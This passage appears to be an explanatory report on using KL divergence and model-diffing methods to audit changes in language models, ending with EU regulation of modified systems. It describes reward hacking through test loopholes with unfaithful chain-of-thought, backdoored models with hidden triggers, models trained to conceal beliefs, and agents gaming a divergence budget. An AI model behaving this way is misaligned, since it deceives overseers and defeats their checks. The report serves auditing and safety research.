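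$\chi^2$ is hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' states and actions, and calculate the ratio from its output. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, report that the original method trained this network too little, so policies still entered states that the reference never visits. The proxy's correlation with the true reward does not cover such states. Training the network longer greatly reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, however, its outputs stayed small for every policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed rare events. Their theorem's bound on the error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. They also point out that the strength of a penalty can't be chosen by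 the true reward, as it was in the table, when the true reward is unknown.

The problem largely disappears for a single chatbot reply. The state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each text, so Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of actions equals the KL divergence of occupancy. They expect the two to differ when language models use tools or hold longer conversations.

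Even then, the total divergence over a run limits how much the outcomes can change. The environment responds to an action the same way whichever policy chose it, so the divergence between complete histories is the sum of the action divergences. No summary of a history can diverge by more than that sum. In the insulin example, the divergences for the day's doses add up to 1.44 nats, and the shift in the daily total accounts for all of it. An auditor can avoid the mistake by adding up the divergence over the full run, or by measuring an outcome directly, such as the hours a patient spends outside the healthy range.

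### The reference may permit what trusted people never would

Language models learn to imitate people by predicting what people wrote. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that another model can stay close to such an imitator while behaving completely differently from the people being imitated. The imitator has seen only a limited sample of their behaviour, so it has to give some probability to acts they would never perform.

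Unlike ordinary distances, KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. Suppose the people never perform a certain act, the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, and the deployed model performs it one time in a hundred. The people's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats and the deployed model's is 0.014, but the deployed model's divergence from the people is infinite.

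Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which means it considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. Each explanation has an alternative that predicts the same behaviour until some event E happens, then the pursuit of as much reward as possible. If E has never happened, both explanations fit the past equally well. The alternative needs a longer program, because it has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans. If this takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the imitator gives the alternatives a combined weight of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$. An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue near-maximal reward with a total divergence of at most about $\Delta\ln 2$ nats, however long it continues.

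If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, the total is 693 nats. Over a million tokens, that is 0.0007 nats per token, about a seventieth of the 0.05 in the example of a harmless change of tone.

More training data helps very little. The simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex over time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets. The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is a bad outcome. Cohen and colleagues argue it often would be, for instance if an agent could secure that reward permanently only by taking control of its own reward.

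**The silent teacher.** Nobody can build the ideal imitator, so the researchers tested the idea with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student, and the agent, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. An automatic rater rewarded the agent for the positive sentiment of each of the student's replies. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent's design capped its total divergence from Mixtral at either 10 or 20 nats.

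With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student also said nothing. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't fully enforce the silence, but it used almost all of its budget on doing so. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. These results come from three runs at 20 nats and three at 10, after the researchers discarded a fourth 10-nat run that had learned too little.

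The total matters more than the per-token figure because most of the agent's divergence comes at the start. Once a conversation contains several empty replies, Mixtral itself becomes more likely to produce them, so continuing the pattern adds almost nothing to the divergence. Averaged over the 256 tokens, 10 nats is only 0.039 per token, less than the harmless change of tone. When the researchers lengthened the conversations without raising the total, the per-token divergence fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20.

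A total divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always produce a kind of conversation that the reference produces only once in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing in even one in 22,000 of the human conversations Mixtral learned from. If they are right, the agent is further from the human writers than from Mixtral, which imitates them. They acknowledge that the experiment leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

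The proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference. It keeps every explanation of the trusted people's behaviour that remains plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose there are two plausible explanations of how trusted people answer the question about cleaning products, and they match the two columns of the original example.

| First token | First explanation | Second explanation | Pessimistic imitator |
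|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| "It" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Ask a person for help | – | – | 0.10 |

If the true explanation is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do. A deployed model's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the people, so any limit on the first also applies to the second.

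The drawback is that the system sometimes has to stop and ask for help, and in very unfamiliar situations it may be unable to act without it. Cohen and colleagues prove that these requests become rare over time, but they also expect the method to hold back superhuman performance. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the method, so it has no experimental support.

An auditor can partly answer this argument by using a release that has passed its own tests as the reference. The auditor can then trust that model directly, without knowing how far its behavior is from that of the people it learned from. This works for situations that the tests covered. In a new situation, the reference may give a simple harmful act a probability that nobody has checked.

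Switching to total variation distance would make this problem worse. A tolerance of 0.01 would allow a model to commit a catastrophic act in 1% of replies even if the reference never would. The deployed-first KL divergence would be infinite in that case, which is why Cohen and colleagues regard KL as the safer choice.

### Rare replies can earn enormous rewards

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a proxy reward as the reply's true usefulness plus an error that is occasionally huge. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. In that case, a model can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference arbitrarily small.

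A model can behave badly while staying close to its reference by making one kind of extreme reply slightly more common. Suppose the reference earns a reward above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and the deployed model does so with probability $1/t$. The extreme replies then raise the average reward by at least about 1, whatever $t$ is.

| Reward of the extreme replies | Frequency under the reference | Frequency when deployed | KL | Chi-squared |
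|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 100 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |

The KL divergence shrinks because the probability of the extreme replies falls faster than their log-ratio grows. A model can get a larger gain by making the replies more extreme instead of more frequent. If the reference had a light tail, with probability $e^{-t}$ of a reward above $t$, the same gain would require 0.94, 0.99 and 1.00 nats in the three cases, so more extreme replies would not reduce the divergence.

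Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true usefulness is light-tailed, its average can't move far when the KL divergence is small. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the model becomes no more useful than the reference. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Such a model matches the reference nearly all the time, as the blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out, so an auditor who samples replies might notice nothing.

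The evidence on real reward models is fairly reassuring. The researchers used two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely finds the most extreme cases, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would rate very highly. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would take 13.35 nats of divergence, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A stronger search might find a sequence that raises the reward more for the same divergence.

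Light tails don't make a KL limit safe, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true reward fall as their models diverged, and Kwa and colleagues suspect this happened because error and usefulness were related. Their proof that a weak KL penalty gives good results with light tails assumes the two are independent. They also say that the low-divergence models in their theorem are only one way to earn a high reward, and that training may find others first.

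The simplest defence is to cap the reward. A programming task that gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing can't produce catastrophic Goodhart, although models still cheat on such tasks. A cap can also distort the goal. If the reward for a share-trading agent cuts off very large gains and losses, the agent has no incentive to make those gains larger or those losses smaller.

Another defence is to use a different divergence, such as chi-squared, which rises in the table as KL falls. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* draws the same conclusion from Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests capping how much more likely any action may become than it is under the reference. With a tenfold cap, a reply that the reference gives once in a million times could appear at most about once in 100,000.

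Neither measure removes the auditor's sampling problem. In the last row of the table, an auditor would need about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one extreme reply, and any estimate of chi-squared from a sample without one would be close to zero.

### Harm on rare inputs averages away

A model can also behave exactly like its reference except when it receives a particular input, such as a company's name or a certain date. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 sets off the bad behaviour, and the divergence on that prompt is 50 nats. This adds only 0.0005 nats to the average divergence per prompt, but a model that receives a million prompts a day would behave badly ten times a day.

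The auditor has to try about 300,000 different prompts to have a 95% chance of finding one that triggers the behaviour, assuming the prompts resemble real traffic. Full access to the probabilities makes a triggering prompt easy to recognise, since 50 nats would stand out, but doesn't help the auditor find one. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in a model so that nobody can find it with a practical number of queries.

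In Cohen and colleagues' theory, the divergence is the worst case over everything the agent might observe, so a trigger would count in full however rarely it appears. But nobody can search all possible inputs to a real language model for the worst one.

Dividing the traffic by topic can help with less carefully hidden triggers, provided the auditor chooses the right topic. If all the triggering prompts concern a topic that makes up 1% of traffic, one in 1,000 prompts on that topic sets off the behaviour. The average divergence for the topic is 0.05 nats, a hundred times the overall figure, and about 3,000 prompts on the topic are enough.

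A developer could instead run the reference over every reply the service sends and check each reply's log-ratio. Suppose the model also has the harmless change of tone, which gives ordinary 400-token replies an average log-ratio of 20 nats and a standard deviation of 6.3. If the log-ratios follow a bell curve, an alarm set at 50 nats would catch roughly five of the ten harmful replies on a day with a million replies, and raise about one false alarm. Real log-ratios may have heavier tails than a bell curve, which would mean more false alarms. Monitoring also finds the behaviour only after someone has triggered it.

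### Training against the measure changes what it shows

In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom published *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Their team at the UK AI Security Institute had trained open models on programming problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. The tests had three known loopholes, which the instructions described and asked the model not to use. But the reward depended only on passing the tests, and the models learned to use the loopholes.

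A KL penalty did not stop this, but it made the reasoning less faithful. The researchers call reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't match what the model then does, for example if the model writes about solving the problem honestly and then cheats. Olmo-3-32b's reasoning was less faithful with the penalty than without it for all three random seeds they used. With Qwen-2.5-32b, trained with one seed, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

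Their preferred explanation is that the reward trains the model to cheat, while the penalty discourages it from writing about cheating because the reference rarely would. This is possible when the model can find the loophole without reasoning. In separate tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini could almost always find known exploits without any written reasoning.

Two results support this explanation. Applying the penalty only to the final code, not the reasoning, roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning. Divergence on the reasoning tokens was also much lower in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in one where the researchers rewarded faithfulness, so a small divergence there was a sign that the model had stopped mentioning the cheating.

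Averaging divergence over all tokens could easily mislead an auditor, because long reasoning that hardly diverges dilutes the divergence in the code. The auditor should therefore add up the divergence over the reasoning and over the answer, and report the two totals separately.

The researchers also tried a small penalty for unfaithful reasoning (−0.5, compared with +4 for a successful hack). This made the reasoning almost completely faithful, though they worry that training directly on faithfulness could backfire. Models that cheated openly also misbehaved about three times as often on other tests. A developer who keeps the reasoning faithful without stopping the cheating may therefore have a model that is easier to monitor but worse behaved.

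The researchers are unsure how much their finding matters for the leading companies' models, because they don't know which companies use a KL penalty. The loopholes were easy, and the same three worked on every problem, so the models may simply have memorised them. Better models might describe their actions more faithfully from the start. The researchers also haven't established the mechanism behind the finding, and they want to repeat the work with larger models and more realistic tasks.

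Theory does give a reason to expect a KL penalty to leave cheating in place. If every passing reply earns the same reward, the ideal result of training with the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\rho$ is the reference, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Every passing reply to a prompt becomes more likely by the same factor. As *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves, hacks then make up the same share of passing replies to that prompt as they did under the reference.

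Suppose the reference passes the tests on a problem 5% of the time, and a fifth of those passes are hacks. If training raises the pass rate to 95%, hacks go from 1% of all replies to 19%. The divergence is 2.65 nats, the same as it would be if every passing reply were correct.

Moya and colleagues prove a more general version of this. The training record, including the model's probabilities and anything calculated from them, would be the same whichever of the passing replies were really correct. Divergence from the starting model is calculated from those probabilities, so neither it nor any other monitor that relies only on the record can detect whether the model is cheating. Somebody has to check whether passing replies are correct. In their experiments, including one with a language model, checking only some of the replies gave enough information to reduce the hacks and increase the correct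 answers.

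## What can be learned from the content of the difference?

A divergence score doesn't show which outputs changed, so an auditor who finds a high score can't yet judge whether the change is harmful. Model diffing methods describe the difference between two models, and the main ones differ widely in the model access they need.

| Method | Access it needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores from both models | A list of words the deployed model favours |
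| Comparing paired replies | Text from both models | Sentences describing the differences |
| Amplification | Next-token scores from both models at every step of a reply | Replies in which the differences are exaggerated |
| Crosscoders | Weights of both models | Internal features that only one model uses |
| Introspection adapters | Weights of the deployed model, and an adapter trained for the same original model | The model's own description of what it learned |

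### Words that the fine-tuned model favours

Before a language model assigns probabilities to the next token, it computes a raw score for each one, called a logit. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare these scores on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. With their recommended settings, the method works like this:

1. Take 1,000 random web texts and use the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
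2. At each position, subtract the original model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score.
3. List the 100 tokens whose scores rose the most at that position.
4. Count how often each token appears in the 30,000 lists, and keep the 100 most frequent.
5. Give these tokens to a language model agent, which can also question both models, and have it describe what the fine-tuning was about.

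Ranking tokens by the change in score gives the same order as ranking them by the log-ratio in the KL formula. In the cleaning-products example, "Yes" comes first. But KL weights each log-ratio by how often the deployed model produces the token, and Diff Mining doesn't, so a token can top Diff Mining's list even if it is too improbable to appear in a sample of replies.

One test model was a version of Qwen3 1.7B fine-tuned on invented documents that give false advice about baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer. On ordinary web text, its score for "cake" was higher than the original model's at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions. The score rose by an average of 2.94, which makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose score stayed the same.

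*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that training on one narrow subject leaves marks of this kind in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. The marks fade when developers mix ordinary text into the training data, as they often do. Kocher and colleagues tested both methods on cake models trained with up to two parts of ordinary text for each part of false documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens, and the agent using it described the fine-tuning more accurately.

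A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B from an auditing game. Researchers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, to act on them, and to conceal them. Diff Mining found tokens related to more than a third of those beliefs.

| Token | Share of positions where it made the top 100 | Related belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% | The subject of all 52 beliefs |
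| "Kotlin" | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in the programming language Kotlin |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% | They prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong |
| "decimal" | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with a decimal place, even for counting push-ups |

If the changes in score were random, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would rank in the top 100 at only 0.1% of positions. The words in the table clearly come from the training. But Kocher and colleagues already had a list of beliefs to match them to. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would still have to find out that the model puts it in unsuitable recipes.

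The choice of text also affects which beliefs an auditor finds. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which relate to a belief about replies in Spanish. School mathematics problems brought out "odds", which relates to a belief about how to write probabilities. An auditor who uses only English web text could miss both beliefs.

The method can also reveal things that nobody could learn by reading the training data. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and its list included "cats", "kitten" and "furry".

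If a model has learned several things, a single list mixes them up. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried grouping tokens whose scores rise in the same places. They asked for five groups for a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments. One group was about baking and another about programming. A third was almost entirely capitalised word fragments from the training documents' headings, and the last two were mostly word endings and miscellaneous words.

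On harmless fine-tunes, the lists were mostly accurate. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning favoured "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", and a model trained to love mathematics favoured mathematical words in several languages. However, mixing ordinary web text into the training data often raised the scores of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and the web text brought them back. An auditor could easily mistake the higher scores for a sign of harmful fine-tuning.

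Diff Mining needs two models with the same tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. It also works with log-probabilities, but if an interface returns only each model's top five tokens, the two lists may have almost no tokens in common, leaving little to compare.

### Asking a language model to compare replies

A customer who gets only text can have a language model compare the two models' replies. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected replies from two models to 1,000 prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, a language model listed the differences between the two replies. Software then grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group in a sentence of the form "Model A does this more than Model B".

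They compared this with a method that passes all the replies through a third model and finds the features in its activations that occur more often for one model's replies than for the other's. Neither method uses the internals of the models being compared.

A language model judged the resulting sentences on replies to 500 new prompts. A sentence's frequency is the share of reply pairs in which the behaviour appears at all, and its accuracy is the share of those pairs in which it names the right model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures, but the descriptions written by a language model were more general and easier to use than those from the feature method. When one model began to use more tables, for example, the feature method reported an increase in vertical bars and hyphens.

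Both methods detected that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The language-model method's sentence about this was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 pairs (3.4%). Only the language-model method detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user is a woman. They detected that its replies were shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken, but these changes were only a side effect of the training. Kempf and colleagues investigated the failure and found that the model had not expressed the assumption in any of the replies, and few of the prompts gave it a reason to.

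The researchers also compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. Both methods found differences that Google hadn't documented. The preview used tables in 13.9% of replies, compared with 0.7% for the stable version, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%. The stable version was more conversational. Changes like these would raise a divergence score, but a customer could see from the descriptions that they concern only style.

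Kempf and colleagues also used KL divergence to find the tokens on which two models disagreed most. This located the disagreements, but most were about formatting. They suspect that it will always be hard to describe behaviour in general terms with methods that work on single tokens.

They don't consider their methods ready to be used alone as a safety audit. One reason is that their evaluation checks only the differences a method reports, not the ones it missed. Rare behaviour is especially easy to miss, because one or two examples among 1,000 pairs are too few to form a group. An auditing agent that chooses its own prompts, like the one in *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents*, can follow up a possible difference by looking for more examples.

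### Making rare behaviour common

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to exaggerate the difference between two models. Goodfire is an interpretability company. At each step of a reply, the software computes both models' scores and combines them:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}}),$$

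where $\ell_{\text{before}}$ and $\ell_{\text{after}}$ are the scores before and after training and $\alpha$ is the strength of the amplification. It draws a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token.

This is the same as multiplying each token's probability under the new model by $(p/q)^{\alpha}$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In the cleaning-products example, amplification with $\alpha=1$ raises the deployed model's share of "Yes" answers from 15% to 37%. In a longer reply, amplification applies at every token, so even a very slight tendency can dominate the text.

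Goodfire tried this on three models. The last two columns below give the number of replies an auditor would need for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

| Model | Normal rate | Amplified rate | Replies needed normally | Replies needed with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on medical advice that was 5% bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 30,000 | 90 |
| A model with a backdoor, tested without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 15,000 | 150 |
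| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of an ordinary training run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | Unknown | 75 |

The first row is the rate of harmful answers to one non-medical question, about a marriage. An audit that would have taken 30,000 replies takes 90, so the auditor can test hundreds of prompts instead of one with the same number of replies.

The backdoored model was trained to repeat a hateful phrase whenever the prompt contains a trigger. Amplification made the phrase 100 times as common without the trigger, but only because the backdoor leaked, and the model already produced the phrase in one of every 5,000 ordinary replies. If a backdoored model's scores matched the original's exactly whenever the trigger was absent, there would be no difference to amplify. Goodfire says future work needs a better-made test model.

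The OLMo result comes from an ordinary training run that wasn't designed to cause harm. The prompt asked the model to say something harmful to parents who were planning a birthday party. Before the run, the model refused in all 50,000 attempts. By the end it complied once in 100, so the amplified replies had correctly predicted a change that normal sampling couldn't yet detect. The change was minor, though. Typical replies included "Your birthday is meaningless" and complaints about forgetful parents. An auditor who saw only the rate of 1 in 25 might have stopped the run over petty insults.

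Goodfire warns that amplification can find a behaviour but can't measure how common it is, because it exaggerates the rate by design. Estimating the real rate requires going back to the normal model. The amplification strength also needs adjusting for each pair of models. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model, 1 for the backdoor and 20 for OLMo. Too high a value produces incoherent text. Kocher and colleagues point out that if training has made a token more likely but still very improbable, the text may become incoherent before amplification makes the token appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it never generates text from the amplified scores.

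### Features that only one model uses

A change that doesn't show in a model's replies may still show in its activations. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder, like the one in the reward-hacking monitor, that learns a single dictionary of features for two models. Each feature has a direction in each model's activations, and the crosscoder learns to reconstruct both models' activations from the same active features.

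If a feature's direction has length $a$ in the first model and $b$ in the second, the ratio $a/(a+b)$ shows which model uses it. A value near 0.5 means both do, and one near 1 means only the first does. However, training favours shared features, because one feature that serves both models reduces two errors at once. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) compares this to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the fact that English has no word for it.

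Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare models from different developers, with different designs and tokenizers, whereas earlier work had compared models with their own fine-tuned versions. They trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations and reserved part of each crosscoder's dictionary for each model alone.

To test what a feature does, they raised or lowered its activity artificially and watched how the replies changed. They found these features:

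- **Chinese Communist Party alignment**, in Alibaba's Qwen3 8B but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Lowering it made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, and raising it produced propaganda. A DeepSeek model had a similar feature.
- **American exceptionalism**, in Llama but not in Qwen. Raising it made Llama assert that the United States is superior to other countries. Lowering it had no clear effect.
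- **Refusal over copyright**, in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b but not in the DeepSeek model. Raising it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Lowering it made the model attempt to reproduce song lyrics, mostly inaccurately.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features because of earlier research, but the copyright feature was new to them, so it is the best evidence that a crosscoder can find a difference nobody was looking for.

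They also warn that most features assigned to only one model don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. A single comparison can produce thousands of these features, so the researchers used automatic descriptions to pick out the ones that sounded concerning, then tested those by changing their activity and running separate evaluations. They recommend that auditors do the same. In simulated data where they knew the real differences, they found more of them by reserving part of the dictionary, but this usually produced more false ones too.

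Chance also affects what a crosscoder finds. In five training runs, the party-alignment feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature appeared four times. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. An auditor who doesn't find a feature in one run can't conclude that it is absent.

Auditing an update usually means comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, and crosscoders worked poorly for this in Jiralerspong and Bricken's preliminary experiments. The experiments produced "mirror features", a problem earlier studies had also reported. Their main comparisons are between unrelated models, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate for harmless fine-tunes. Anthropic suggests that a tool like this might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but that would have required comparing a model with its own fine-tuned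 version.

Two other proposals address this problem. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the difference between the base and chat models' activations found far more chat-specific features than a crosscoder did. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) keeps only the strongest direction of the change in each weight matrix, on the grounds that ordinary comparisons fail to isolate the unusual behaviour auditors want to find.

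### Training a model to describe what it learned

Someone still has to interpret features and word lists. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a system that translates activations into plain language can also translate the difference between two models' activations. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the fine-tuned model describe itself.

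An introspection adapter is a small add-on to a model's weights that trains the model to describe its own behaviour when asked. A single adapter was trained across about 600 fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or always choosing the cheapest house. A second round of training rewarded accurate descriptions over invented ones. The auditor attaches the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same original model and asks the model general questions about its behaviour.

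| Test | With the adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models trained to hide a concerning behaviour | 59% of investigations succeeded | 53% with the next-best tool |
| 9 covertly fine-tuned models | 57.8% average success | – |
| The model with 52 false beliefs | Described 16 | Described 2 without the adapter |

The 57.8% success rate comes from 26 successes in 45 attempts, five for each model. The adapter identified seven of the nine models at least once. In each attempt, a language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so the figure doesn't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm.

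The 16 described beliefs are 31% of the total, slightly less than Diff Mining's share. But a statement that the model favours chocolate in recipes is far more useful to an auditor than the word "chocolate". Even with the adapter, the model never stated the goal behind all 52 beliefs, which was to earn high scores from reward models.

The adapter's main weakness is false reports. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that a model with none of the behaviours from the adapter's training tends to report some of them anyway. Even the original Llama did this, before any fine-tuning. In another test, for models that deliberately do badly on evaluations, 33.0% of those models' replies reported something of the kind, but so did 15.8% of replies from models with unrelated hidden behaviours.

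In an outside test, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tried an introspection adapter on fine-tunes of Qwen3 14B with seven different hidden behaviours. Every report was correct for some behaviours, but none was correct for others, where more than 95% of the reports described a behaviour the model didn't have. An auditor who doesn't already know the hidden behaviour can't tell these cases apart, because the reports sound equally confident in both.

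Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a new adapter for each model they audit. They measure how the model's activations on its fine-tuning data differ from those on ordinary prompts, then train the adapter to keep the activations close to that difference while the model answers questions about itself. The method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports. It requires the fine-tuning data, which a provider has but an outside auditor often doesn't.

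The best evidence on ordinary fine-tunes comes from Yoshida and colleagues, who collected 213 public models and trained adapters on most of them to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category of harmful request. They then tested the adapters on models from other uploaders, first in the categories used for training and then in four new ones. They also designed an adapter that receives the original model's activations and the change caused by fine-tuning as separate inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

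| Test | Always giving the most common answer | Standard adapter | Adapter with separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, familiar categories | 64.6 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 14B, new categories | 48.4 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | 53.7 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, new categories | 51.0 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The standard adapter beat the constant answer in only one of the four tests. The new design did better in all four, though by less than one percentage point in the last. Each row is based on only about a dozen Qwen models or nine Gemma models, so the smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. A simple classifier trained on the models' activations was roughly as accurate as the standard adapter, but it can't describe the change in words.

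## What could regulators and outside auditors do with such a measure?

How laws apply to an AI product often depends on whether it has changed since it was approved. Measuring its divergence from the approved version seems an obvious way to check, but none of the main rules in Europe, the United States or Britain requires this.

### When the law treats a system as changed

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements on accuracy, data, human oversight and other matters. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have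 their own safety laws.

The law treats a high-risk system as new after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition contains no numeric threshold. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out that a provider who makes such a change has to complete another assessment and wait for another certificate. Providers therefore have a reason to describe their updates as minor.

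The definition doesn't track divergence closely. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, works through cases like these:

| Change | Divergence of the underlying model | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| A company turns a general chatbot into a tool that ranks CVs | None | A new high-risk system, with the company as its provider |
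| A personnel department lowers the score needed for a shortlist | None, though the shortlists change | Unclear |
| A provider retrains a system within limits set at the first assessment | Possibly large | Not a substantial modification |
| A vendor replaces the language model inside a hiring system | Probably large | Depends on what the first assessment allowed for |

Divergence could still be evidence that a change has affected compliance. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists changes that matter for reassessment, including an update that materially changes accuracy and a new procedure for stopping the system. A comparison of outputs could detect the change in accuracy but not the new procedure. CERRE suggests that official guidance could include quantitative thresholds where feasible, for example on performance. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial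 modification.

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) issued in July, a company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one if the modification takes enough computation. The law firm Orrick's guide, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), gives the threshold as a third of the computation used to train the original.

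The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is easy to document but is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. In the *DataShield* experiments, fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples raised its share of harmful replies from 5.9% to 91.0%. If the examples averaged 300 tokens and training passed over them three times, the fine-tuning used 0.9 million tokens. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion. For a model of fixed size, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so this fine-tuning would have needed over five million times as much computation to reach the threshold.

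### Changes agreed in advance

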